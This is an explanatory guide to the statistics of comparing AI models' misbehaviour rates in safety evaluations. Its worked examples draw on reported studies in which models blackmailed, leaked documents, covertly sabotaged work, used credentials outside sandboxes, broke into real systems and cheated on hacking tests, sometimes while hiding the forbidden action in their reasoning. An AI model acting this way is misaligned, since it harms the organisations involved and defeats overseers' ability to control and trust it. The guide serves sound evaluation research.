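News reports often use ratios, such as "eleven times as likely to sabotage". That ratio compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, which covertly sabotaged 11 of 20 runs, with Kimi K2.6, which did so in 1 of 20. If Kimi had sabotaged one more run, the ratio would have been 5.5, and if it had sabotaged none, the ratio would have been infinite. The difference between the two rates is 50 percentage points, and it would have been 45 or 55 points in those cases.

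The usual interval for a ratio, the Katz interval, uses the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√(1/k_A + 1/k_B − 1/n_A − 1/n_B)

A count of 11 adds 0.09 under the square root, while a count of 1 adds 1. The interval, 1.6 to 77, therefore depends almost entirely on the single Kimi run. The Koopman interval, which Fagerland and colleagues found more accurate, is 2.2 to 64.

The Katz formula divides by zero when a model has no misbehaving runs. A common fix is to add half a misbehaving run to each model's count. For counts of 11 and 0, this gives a ratio of 23 with an interval of 1.4 to 365, but the upper limit is a product of the added half-run. Koopman's interval of 3.3 to infinity describes the evidence better, because 20 clean runs can't rule out an underlying rate of nearly zero.

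Ratios are more stable when both counts are larger. *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* compares many methods on medical data in which 36 of 154 patients responded in one group and 12 of 77 in the other. The ratio of the response rates is 1.5, and most of the methods give an interval that starts between 0.8 and 0.9 and ends between 2.6 and 2.8. The guide also has code for Newcombe's and Koopman's methods. For misbehavior studies, it is safer to report the difference and the raw counts, and to add a ratio only when both models have misbehaved about ten times or more.

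### One leak in a control condition

In 2025, Anthropic also ran control versions of its blackmail and espionage scenarios, with no threat to the model and no conflict of goals. No model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak of documents was in one of Llama 4 Maverick's 100 runs. Comparing that one leak with another model's zero gives p = 1. The leak is no evidence that Llama 4 Maverick leaks more readily than the others, because a single leak had to come from one of the models.

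The control was mainly meant to compare each model with itself. Llama 4 Maverick leaked in 44 of 100 runs when the company's plans conflicted with its goal, far too many for chance to explain. The evidence is weaker for the models that leaked least. If each model had 100 control runs, comparing GPT-4o's 6 leaks with 0 in the control gives p = 0.029, and comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7's 4 with 0 gives p = 0.12. Anthropic's conclusion that the conflict caused the leaks is convincing for the models as a group, but Claude Sonnet 3.7's runs alone don't establish it for that model.

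In the emergency-alert scenario, Anthropic excluded models that canceled the alert in more than 1% of control runs. With 100 runs per model, the data can't support such a fine cutoff. Comparing 2 cancellations with 1 gives p = 1, and comparing 7 with 1 gives p = 0.065. A model would need 8 cancellations to differ at the 5% level from a model with 1. The rule may be a sensible filter, but it doesn't show that every excluded model was more confused than those that remained.

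The filter also makes it unclear whether one model's reported rate differs from its control rate. GPT-4.5 Preview passed the filter, then canceled the alert in 7 of 100 runs when it had a motive. The p-value for the difference is 0.014 if the model never canceled in the control and 0.065 if it canceled once, as the filter allowed. A chart showing each model's control count beside its main result would settle which p-value applies.

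### Overlapping intervals

Greenland and colleagues give two rules for reading a chart with 95% intervals. If two intervals don't overlap, a test based on the same assumptions will find a significant difference. If one interval contains the other model's reported rate, the test won't find one. If the intervals overlap but neither contains the other model's rate, the reader has to run the test. These rules are exact for bell-curve intervals and a good guide for Wilson intervals.

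GPT-4.1's two blackmail rates differ significantly at the 5% level, even though their intervals overlap. The same is true of the intervention rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose intervals are 76% to 99% and 43% to 82%.

Requiring that the two intervals not overlap is too strict a test because it adds the margins of error together. For the underlying rates to be equal when the intervals barely overlap, both would have to be near the ends where the intervals meet, which is less likely than either one being there. Newcombe's formula accounts for this by taking the square root of the sum of the squared margins.

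Using narrower intervals on a chart makes overlap a better guide to whether two rates differ. *Rate adaptive pacing in people with chronic heart failure* uses 84% intervals because two of them just fail to overlap when p is about 0.05. GPT-4.1's 84% Wilson intervals, 74% to 85% and 86% to 94%, don't overlap. But readers expect 95% intervals, so a table of differences is usually clearer.

The mistake is still common enough that *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* warns biologists about it. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination*, which compares AI models, handles it well by telling readers not to treat overlap between its Wilson intervals as a formal comparison.

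### Showing that two models are similar

A non-significant result doesn't show that two models misbehave at the same rate. If one model misbehaves in 3 of 20 runs and another in 0 of 20, Fisher's test gives p = 0.23. The data are compatible with both equal rates and a gap of 15 points or more. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* quotes the advice in a 2019 *Nature* commentary that scientists should never conclude there is "no difference" merely because a p-value exceeds 0.05.

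To support a claim that two models' rates are similar, researchers need an *equivalence test*. Before the study, they choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one for each direction, to see whether the data rule out a difference larger than the margin. At the 5% level, both tests pass when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero. The interval is 90% because each test has its own 5% risk of error.

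| Comparison | 90% Newcombe interval for the gap | Equivalent within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 96 and 95 of 100 | −4 to 6 points | Yes |
| 80 and 79 of 100 | −8.4 to 10.4 points | No |
| 0 and 0 of 100 | −2.6 to 2.6 points | Yes |
| 0 and 0 of 20 | −12 to 12 points | No |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 blackmailed in 80 and 79 of 100 runs, but 100 runs per model are too few to establish that their rates are within 10 points of each other. The same is true of two models that each show no misbehavior in 20 runs. A developer that calls its model "as safe as" a competitor's based on two such results has no statistical support for the claim, even with a 10-point margin, which is already generous for a behavior like sabotage.

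A one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test, suits a developer that wants to show a new model isn't much worse than the old one. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* applied five kinds of interval to non-inferiority trials of antibiotics. The textbook interval showed non-inferiority in 170 of 216 cases and Newcombe's in 165. The choice of formula therefore affected the conclusion in only a few cases, where the result was close to the margin.

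In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, Halsey (2025) also recommends likelihood ratios and Bayes factors, which compare how well "no difference" and a stated alternative predict the data. These methods can provide evidence that two rates are exactly equal, but the rates of two different AI models almost certainly differ at least slightly, so it is more useful to test whether the difference falls within a chosen margin.

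### Comparing many models at once

A chart of 16 models contains 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. If all 16 had the same underlying rate, tests with a true 5% false alarm rate would still flag six pairs on average. Fisher's test would flag somewhat fewer. A reader who tests only the most striking gap in the chart faces the same problem, because they chose it from all 120 pairs.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 0.05 cutoff by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. For 120 pairs, the cutoff is 0.00042. If two models have 100 runs each and one never misbehaves, the other must misbehave in at least 12 runs for the difference to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11 covert sabotages in 20 runs, compared with 0 in 20 for another model, would pass with a p-value of 0.00015.

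*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many differences. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The p-values depend on one another because each model appears in several pairs. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) states that the method is valid under any such dependence.

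The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false alarms among the gaps a study flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls it by comparing the k-th smallest of K p-values with 0.05 × k/K. It finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this threshold, then flags that gap and every gap with a smaller p-value.

The next table applies all three methods to one model from each of four developers in Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario. Each count is the number of runs with any unauthorized intervention, covert or open.

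| Pair | Runs out of 20 | p | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | 19, 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00833 | 0.00833 | 0.00833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 | 19, 11 | 0.00836 | 0.00833 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 13, 5 | 0.0248 | 0.00833 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | 19, 13 | 0.0436 | 0.00833 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
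| Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 | 11, 5 | 0.105 | 0.00833 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 | 13, 11 | 0.75 | 0.00833 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, four of the six gaps are significant. One remains significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and three under Benjamini–Hochberg. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which has an uncorrected p-value of 0.044, is not significant under any of the three corrections.

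Two of these decisions are extremely close. The comparison of Gemini 3.1 Pro with Kimi K2.6 misses the Bonferroni cutoff by 0.00003, which is too small a margin to determine whether the gap is real. Such close results are a good reason to publish the p-values and intervals as well as the verdicts.

The right method depends on how harmful a false alarm would be. Holm suits a public claim that one company's model misbehaves more than another's. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for deciding which gaps deserve more runs, because a false alarm then wastes only some computing time. Bonferroni's only advantage over Holm is simplicity. Researchers can also reduce the number of comparisons by choosing them in advance. A developer that compares its new model only with 15 others has to correct for 15 tests, instead of the 120 needed to compare all 16 models with one another.

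### Intervals for ranks

People often read a chart of misbehavior rates as a ranking, so it helps to show how uncertain each model's rank is. Neuhof and Benjamini's method uses pairwise tests to build an interval for a model's rank. It works as follows, with rank 1 for the highest misbehavior rate.

1. Test the model against each of the others, using one-sided tests in both directions.
2. Apply Holm's method at 2.5% in each direction.
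3. Count the models with significantly higher rates. The best-supported top position is one more than that number.
4. Count the models with significantly lower rates and subtract that number from the total number of models. This gives the bottom position.

The original examples use a test for models that answer the same questions, but one-sided Fisher tests are suited to separate runs of a scenario. In the four-model example, the rank interval is only 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1 to 4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 2 to 4 for Kimi K2.6 and 3 to 4 for GPT-5.4.

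Gemini 3.1 Pro's interval contains only first place, yet Claude Opus 4.6's interval also includes first place. This can happen because the 95% guarantee applies to each interval separately, not to all four together. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that the guarantee also doesn't hold for a model chosen because of its rank. A headline about whichever model came first would therefore need a stricter method.

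For the 16 models in Anthropic's blackmail chart, the same procedure gives Claude Opus 4 a rank between 1 and 5 and DeepSeek-R1 a rank between 4 and 11. A hundred runs per model are therefore enough to identify the upper part of the chart, but DeepSeek-R1's rank remains very uncertain.

Bootstrapping the ranks is unreliable when models are tied. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time with ties, compared with 98% for the Holm-based method. Ties are likely in misbehavior studies, where many models may have underlying rates close to zero.

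### Partial pooling

Bayesian statisticians often handle many comparisons by adjusting the estimated rates instead of the cutoffs. In *partial pooling*, the estimate for each model moves toward the average for all models, and it moves further when the data give little sign that the models differ. A simple version is

adjusted rate = (k + m × r) / (n + m)

Here k is the number of misbehaving runs out of n, r is the average rate across models, and m is the number of imaginary runs at that rate added to each model's data. The value of m is (n − V)/(V − 1), where V is the variance of the models' counts divided by n × r × (1 − r), the variance expected by chance alone. If V is 1 or less, the models vary no more than expected by chance, and each model's estimated rate is r.

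For the 13 models in Lynch and colleagues' leaking scenario, V is 1.09, so m is about 202. Claude Opus 4.7's rate falls from 15% to 4.5%. Among the other models, rates of 5% become 3.6% and rates of 0% become 3.2%.

The 12 models in the sabotage scenario vary much more in how often they intervened without authorization. V is about 4.5 and m about 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate falls from 95% to about 85% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 65% to about 61%, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to about 25.

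A full Bayesian analysis also treats m as uncertain and produces an interval for each model's rate and for each gap between models. This is worth doing because 13 models provide little information about m, so the figure of 202 could easily be far off.

The main danger of pooling in safety work is that it can hide a real outlier. If one model has a serious flaw that the others lack, pooling in a small study will pull its estimated rate toward theirs. Pooling also assumes that nothing known beforehand sets some of the models apart. Several Claude models in one study probably resemble each other more than they resemble Grok, so a better analysis might pool within each developer first. Partial pooling is a good way to estimate many noisy rates, but the report should still include the raw counts.

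### Gaps that matter in practice

With enough runs, a test can detect a gap too small to matter in practice. If one model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 runs and another in 140, the p-value is about 0.01, but the gap is only 0.4 percentage points. A gap of that size would hardly affect a choice between the models if the misbehavior were mildly unhelpful replies, but for covert sabotage it could mean 4,000 extra incidents in a million tasks, provided the scenario reflected those tasks.

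A small study, by contrast, can fail to detect a difference that matters. The difference between 3 of 20 and 0 of 20 isn't significant, but a real 15-point difference in how often an agent leaks confidential files would matter to almost any customer. Greenland and colleagues advise readers to check which important effects the interval includes, whatever the p-value. Here Newcombe's interval runs from about −4 to 36 points, so the study rules out neither equal rates nor a very serious difference.

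How large a gap must be to matter also depends on how high the rates are. Even a proven one-point gap between 96% and 95% would not help anyone choose between two models, since both blackmail almost every time in that scenario, but a one-point gap between 1% and 0% could decide which model a company deploys. Researchers should therefore state the smallest important gap before the study, based on the severity of the behavior and the expected number of uses. That gap can then serve as the margin for an equivalence test.

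## Choosing the number of runs in advance

Once researchers have decided on the smallest difference in rates that matters, they can calculate how many runs they need to detect it. Suppose one model leaks confidential files in 20% of runs and another never does. With 20 runs each, Fisher's test gives a significant result only if the first model leaks at least five times. The chance of that is 37%, so most studies of this size would miss the difference.

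*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects a gap of a stated size if that gap exists. In this example it is 37%. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which still leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the gap.

### The sample-size formula

For two models that each get n runs of one scenario, the usual formula is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

- p_A and p_B are the two underlying rates that the study should be able to tell apart. Researchers have to choose them before they see any results.
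- z_α sets the false alarm rate. It is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level.
- z_β sets the power. It is 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%.
- The square brackets hold the variance that one run of each model adds to the comparison.
- The bottom line is the gap squared, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs.

An observed gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the underlying gap must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 in total. Setting the underlying gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

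Telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes roughly 430 runs per model. The per-run variances at the two rates add up to 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Dividing this by the squared gap, 0.0025, gives 55, and multiplying 55 by 2.8² gives the number of runs.

| Underlying rates | Runs per model for 80% power | Expected misbehaving runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 193 and 231 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 22 and 43 |
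| 1% and 5% | 280 (rough) | 3 and 14 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |

The figure for rates of 1% and 5% is rough because the formula relies on a bell curve, which fits badly when one model is expected to misbehave only about three times. With 280 runs per model, Fisher's test has about 76% power rather than 80%. A common correction for Fisher's test increases the number of runs per model by 2 divided by the gap between the two rates, which here is 2 / 0.04, or 50 more runs.

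Miller gives a more general formula for benchmarks that adds a term for how much the gap between the models varies from question to question. In his example, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969 questions.

Comparing many models requires still more runs. With 16 models and a Bonferroni correction for all 120 pairs, z_α rises from 1.96 to about 3.53, so each model needs about 2.4 times as many runs.

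### Count the misbehaving runs

In the last two rows of the table, rates ten times lower require about ten times as many runs, so the expected numbers of misbehaving runs are almost the same. When a behavior is rare, detecting that one model does it twice as often as another takes about 24 cases from the model with the lower rate and 47 from the other, however many runs it takes to collect them.

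When misbehavior is rare, the typical error in its measured rate is about 1/√k of that rate, where k is the number of misbehaving runs. The error is about half the rate with 4 misbehaving runs and about a tenth with 100.

A large total can do little to narrow the uncertainty in a small count. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for cases like four in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The scan found the same four and no others as severe. In an ordinary study, a count of four would give a 95% interval of about 1 to 10 for the expected number, even with 481 million transcripts. Dividing 4 by 481 million also wouldn't give a useful rate, because the first stage of the scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access.

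Researchers with a fixed budget can instead calculate the smallest gap their study could detect, which Miller calls the minimum detectable effect. If one model never misbehaves, Fisher's test has 80% power only when the other model's underlying rate is at least about 31% with 20 runs per model, 8% with 100, or 0.8% with 1,000. Near the middle of the scale, 100 runs per model are enough to distinguish 50% from about 69%. Detecting the one-point gap between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 in Anthropic's blackmail chart, if it is real, would take about 25,600 runs per model.

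Choosing what size of gap to detect is a decision about risk, and developers don't always make it in public. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's system card for those models, Mowshowitz (2026) says Anthropic should make clear what biology result would have triggered its next safety threshold. Developers should likewise state how large an increase in misbehavior rates would be unacceptable, because researchers need that figure to plan a study that can detect it.

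### The Mythos 5.2 sandbox rates

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with results from a test of how often a model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

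The drop from 39% to 3.1% is large enough to detect with few runs. The formula gives about 17 runs per model, and with 20 runs each, Fisher's test would have about 79% power. The headline's claim of "less sandbox-breaking" is well supported as a comparison with Mythos 5, at least for these scenarios.

Distinguishing a rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3% would take about 120,000 independent runs per model. The formula gives this result from a variance of 0.030 + 0.032 = 0.062 and a squared gap of 0.002² = 0.000004. Running both models on the same scenarios could reduce the number of runs needed if the models tended to misbehave in the same ones.

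If Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had the same number of runs, each must have had at least 359, because with fewer, no two whole numbers of misbehaving runs would round to 3.1% and 3.3%. With 359 runs each, the counts would be 11 and 12, a difference of one run. Newcombe's interval for the difference in rates would extend about 2.5 points in one direction and 3 points in the other. Such data would support a claim that the two models' rates are within about 3 points of each other, but not that Mythos 5.2 misbehaves less often.

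### Stopping when a gap appears

The formula assumes that researchers fix the number of runs in advance and test once. Testing as the runs come in and stopping when the gap becomes significant raises the false alarm rate. So does adding 20 runs when p comes out at 0.08, because each extra test is another chance for random variation to produce a significant gap.

Suppose two models misbehave equally rarely and are run alternately on the same scenario. Each misbehaving run is then equally likely to come from either model. A researcher who waits for 20 misbehaving runs and tests once needs a split of at least 15 to 5 for a significant result, and will get a false alarm 4.1% of the time. If the researcher instead tests after every misbehaving run and stops at the first significant split, the false alarm rate rises to 10.7%. The rate is higher still in longer studies. For a test based on the bell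 curve, five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level give a false alarm rate of about 14%, and ten give about 19%. With no limit on the number of runs, a researcher who keeps checking will eventually find a "significant" gap between two identical models.

*Group sequential designs* solve this by fixing the checks in advance and making each one stricter. With one check halfway and one at the end, Pocock's design uses a p-value cutoff of about 0.029 both times, while O'Brien and Fleming's uses about 0.005 halfway and 0.048 at the end. Both keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming design usually suits misbehavior studies better, because it stops early for a gap as large as 39% against 3% and loses almost no statistical power if the study runs to the end.

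Some researchers can't say in advance when they will check. *Always-valid* methods let them look after every run. For the two models taking turns, let a and b be their misbehaving runs so far, and calculate

score = 2^(a + b) × a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!

The score compares how well the counts fit unequal rates, averaged over every possible split, with how well they fit equal rates. If the rates are equal, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so a researcher who stops only when the score reaches 20 has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, however often they check it.

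This method, however, requires stronger evidence than a single planned test. A split of 6 to 0 is enough for the planned test, but here 7 to 0 gives a score of only 16, which is not enough, and it takes 8 to 0 to pass.

The same idea gives an always-valid interval for one model's rate, which contains every underlying rate that the score has not yet ruled out. After 100 clean runs, the interval reaches 7.3%, about twice the Wilson interval's 3.7%. The wider interval is a poor choice for a study of fixed size, but a good one for a developer that tests a model continuously and wants to stop as soon as something looks wrong.

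### Why small studies exaggerate

Low power also exaggerates the gaps that reach significance. In the example at the start of this section, the leaky model's underlying rate was 20%, but with 20 runs the gap would be significant only if the model leaked in at least 5 of them, a reported rate of 25% or more. If researchers publish only significant gaps, every published rate for this model will be too high.

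The table shows how large the exaggeration is when model B never misbehaves and both models have the same number of runs.

| Model A's underlying rate | Runs per model | Chance of a significant gap | Model A's average reported rate when significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 4% | 27% |
| 20% | 20 | 37% | 29% |
| 5% | 100 | 38% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 100 | 94% | 10.3% |

A reader who sees only significant results from 20-run studies can hardly tell a model that misbehaves 10% of the time from one that misbehaves 20% of the time. With enough runs, nearly every study detects the difference, so the significant results no longer come mainly from studies that happened to draw extreme samples.

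When power is very low, a significant result can identify the wrong model as having the higher rate. If the underlying sandbox rates were 3.1% and 3.3%, a study with 359 runs per model would find a significant difference about 5% of the time, hardly more often than if the rates were equal. To be significant, the observed gap would have to be at least 2.6 points, 13 times the real one, and about a third of significant results would show the higher rate for the wrong model.

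The exaggeration also makes follow-up studies too small. Suppose a pilot finds 5 misbehaving runs in 20 for one model and none for the other, and the researchers put 25% and 0% into the formula, which gives 24 runs per model. If the first model's underlying rate is 10%, the follow-up has only about a 9% chance of a significant result, and the likely nonsignificant result will look like evidence that there was no gap. Researchers should therefore choose the rates in the formula using the smallest gap that matters rather than the gap seen in the pilot.

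Publishing every comparison, significant or not, with its interval removes most of the problem. Lynch and colleagues did this for their 20-run scenarios, which helps limit the harm from their small samples.

### What runs cost and when 20 are enough

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An agent usually sends its growing transcript back to the model at every step, so a long run might use 500,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. That would cost $4.80, before any discount for repeated input and excluding the cost of the judge.

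| Runs per model | Cost at $4.80 a run | Cost at 6 cents a run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $96 | $1.20 |
| 430 | about $2,100 | $26 |
| 2,300 | about $11,000 | $138 |
| 120,000 | about $576,000 | $7,200 |

Each response in the 2026 replication of the blackmail scenario cost about six cents. Long agent runs, at $2,100 per model, are affordable for a large laboratory, but the cost adds up over a dozen models and several scenarios, even before human review is included.

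Judging can cost less in some comparisons. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared a small model with later versions of itself. They generated answers so that the versions often gave identical text, then skipped the scores that would cancel out in the comparison. This cut the cost of reaching a set precision by 46% to 51%. The method would save little on agents from different developers, because their long transcripts almost never match.

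Twenty runs are enough to show that a fairly common behavior exists. If the underlying rate is 14% or more, there is at least a 95% chance that one or more of the 20 runs will show it. Britain's AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The Wilson interval is wide, from 11% to 35%, but deciding that this is a serious problem doesn't require a narrower one. At a rate of 9 in 43, 20 runs would show the behavior at least once 99% of the time.

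Twenty runs per model are too few to rank similar models, so a study comparing a dozen models can use a limited budget well by working in two stages. Researchers first give every model 20 runs, fix any problems with the scenario or the judge, and choose the few pairs whose order would affect a decision. They then make several hundred new runs for each model in those pairs and use only the new runs to test the difference between the models in each pair. Leaving out the first 20 runs loses little data, and it keeps lucky results that influenced the choice of pairs from being counted again as evidence.

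## Many runs of one scenario or a few runs of many

An evaluator with several hundred runs per model can use them all on one scenario or divide them among many. If a model misbehaves in 10 of 100 runs of one scenario, the Wilson interval for its misbehavior rate is about 5.5% to 17%, which is fairly precise for that scenario. But the same model might always or never misbehave in another scenario. Dividing the runs among many scenarios covers more situations, but repeated runs of one scenario tend to end alike, so five runs on each of 95 scenarios provide less information than one run on each of 475 scenarios.

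### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, *ρ* (rho), determines how much information is lost by repeating scenarios instead of running new ones. It measures how much more alike two runs of the same scenario are than two runs of different scenarios. It is also the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences in scenarios' underlying rates. ρ is 0 if every scenario has the same underlying rate and 1 if each scenario always ends the same way.

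Two sets of questions with the same average score can have different values of ρ. In an example from NIST, a group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tests. On word problems about small tables, the models mostly got each question right every time or wrong every time. They were less consistent across attempts on questions about logical fallacies, so ρ was lower.

Suppose a study has s scenarios with m runs each, and the overall rate is p. The variance of one run is p(1 − p). A share ρ of it comes from differences between scenarios and averages out only over the s scenarios. The rest comes from chance within scenarios and averages out over all s × m runs. The variance of the reported rate is therefore

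p(1 − p) × [ρ/s + (1 − ρ)/(s × m)] = [p(1 − p)/(s × m)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor on the right is the usual variance for independent runs. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*. The standard error grows by a factor of its square root, and dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

For 100 runs of one scenario and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 50.5. Those 100 runs give about as much information about the average over many scenarios as one run of each of two different scenarios.

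Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ by giving most of their models each question 64 times. ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that require tools and several steps, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining documents. These values are for correct answers, so a ρ of 0.5 is only a reasonable guess for misbehavior. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA tasks, where it succeeded 6.6% of the time. Misbehavior rates are often about that low, so 0.3 is a reasonable guess too.

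The same paper includes a standard error formula that divides by the total number of runs, as if they were all independent. Generalizing beyond the tasks tested requires multiplying that standard error by the square root of the design effect.

### Cheating in the UK institute's hacking tests

The 2026 cheating analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is an example of a study with many scenarios. In each task, a model has to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, by hacking into a simulated system. Cheating means going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the system that hosts the test. All five models tried to cheat without being prompted to.

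| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Count if there were 475 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

All five models probably had 475 runs each, although The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives that figure only for GPT-5.4. The other four rates also match whole numbers of runs out of 475. A random percentage would do so slightly less than half the time, so all four would match by chance only about 5% of the time.

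The 475 runs may be five runs on each of 95 tasks, but this is an inference. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports an average of five runs per task for recent models on tasks of this kind, though that average comes from a different analysis.

If all the runs were independent, the 6.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview would have a p-value of about 0.002. The next table shows how the p-value depends on ρ, assuming 95 tasks with five runs each.

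| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs per model | p for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 475 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 216 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 158 | 0.07 |
| 0.77 | 4.1 | 116 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 0.16 |

The gap is significant at the 5% level only if ρ is below about 0.38. A ρ of 0.5 also widens the interval for GPT-5.4's rate from about 11–18% to about 10–20%.

These p-values treat the 95 tasks as a sample of hacking tasks in general. Finding out which model cheats more on these 95 tasks alone requires a different calculation. Both models faced the same tasks, so the only remaining uncertainty comes from chance within each task. With a ρ of 0.5, that is half the variance, and the p-value falls to about 0.00001. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without differing significantly on the wider population. The cheating data may well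 be such a case, and someone choosing a model for other work needs the answer for the wider population.

This gap is also the largest among the ten possible pairs. Under Holm's method, the smallest p-value must be 0.005 or less, so 0.002 would pass and 0.07 would not.

Combining the models by developer makes the evidence look stronger than it is. OpenAI's three models cheated in 12.7% of 1,425 runs and Anthropic's two in 8.4% of 950. Treating all 2,375 runs as independent gives a p-value of about 0.001 for the difference. But adding models doesn't add tasks, so the comparison still depends on the same 95 tasks.

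Some of the other findings rest on much less data. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases. Each model cheated in only a few dozen runs, and those may have come from a much smaller number of tasks, because one task that reliably provokes cheating adds five cases.

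### Comparing models task by task

The p-value of 0.07 does not account for both models having attempted the same tasks. If some tasks tend to elicit misbehavior from every model and others from none, part of the variation affects both models equally and cancels out when their rates are subtracted. A paired analysis accounts for this shared variation.

1. For each task, subtract the second model's cheating rate from the first's.
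2. Average the 95 differences. The result is the same 6.3 points as before.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the 95 differences by √95 to get the standard error of the gap.
4. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% interval.

Miller gives an equivalent formula, in which r is the correlation between the two models' rates across tasks:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

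With a ρ of 0.5, the standard errors for GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview are about 2.8 and 2.1 points. If r is 0, the standard error of the gap between them is 3.5 points and p is 0.07. If r is 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.5 points and p to 0.01. Any r above about 0.15 would make the gap significant at the 5% level.

Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even for unrelated models, because they tend to find the same questions hard. The same seems likely for cheating. AISI reports that its staff accidentally made one task impossible to solve, and a model tried very persistently to cheat on it. An impossible task would probably lead most models to cheat. But The Decoder reports that the GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while the Claude models got around sandbox restrictions. If some tasks allow the first kind of cheating and others the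 second, the correlation could be low.

The published totals, 67 cheating runs for GPT-5.4 and 37 for Claude Mythos Preview, aren't enough to determine whether the difference is statistically significant, because that depends on whether the models cheated on the same tasks. Suppose each model cheated on only 17 tasks, GPT-5.4 in about four of five runs on each and Claude Mythos Preview in about two of five. With the same totals, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.00003 if both models cheated on the same 17 tasks, and 0.11 if the two sets had no task in common.

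AISI could resolve the question by publishing the number of cheating runs for each model on each task. This wouldn't take much space. NIST put results for 11 models on 40 hacking tasks into one heatmap for an earlier analysis of cheating through internet searches.

Studies that run each scenario once on two models can compare them with McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for paired yes-or-no results. The test counts only the scenarios in which the models behaved differently, no matter how many others there are. If model A alone misbehaved in 15 scenarios and model B alone in 5, the test statistic is (|15 − 5| − 1)²/(15 + 5) = 4.05, which gives p = 0.04.

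### Clustered errors, bootstraps and hierarchical models

Researchers with the full data don't have to guess ρ. They can use one of three common methods that account for the grouping.

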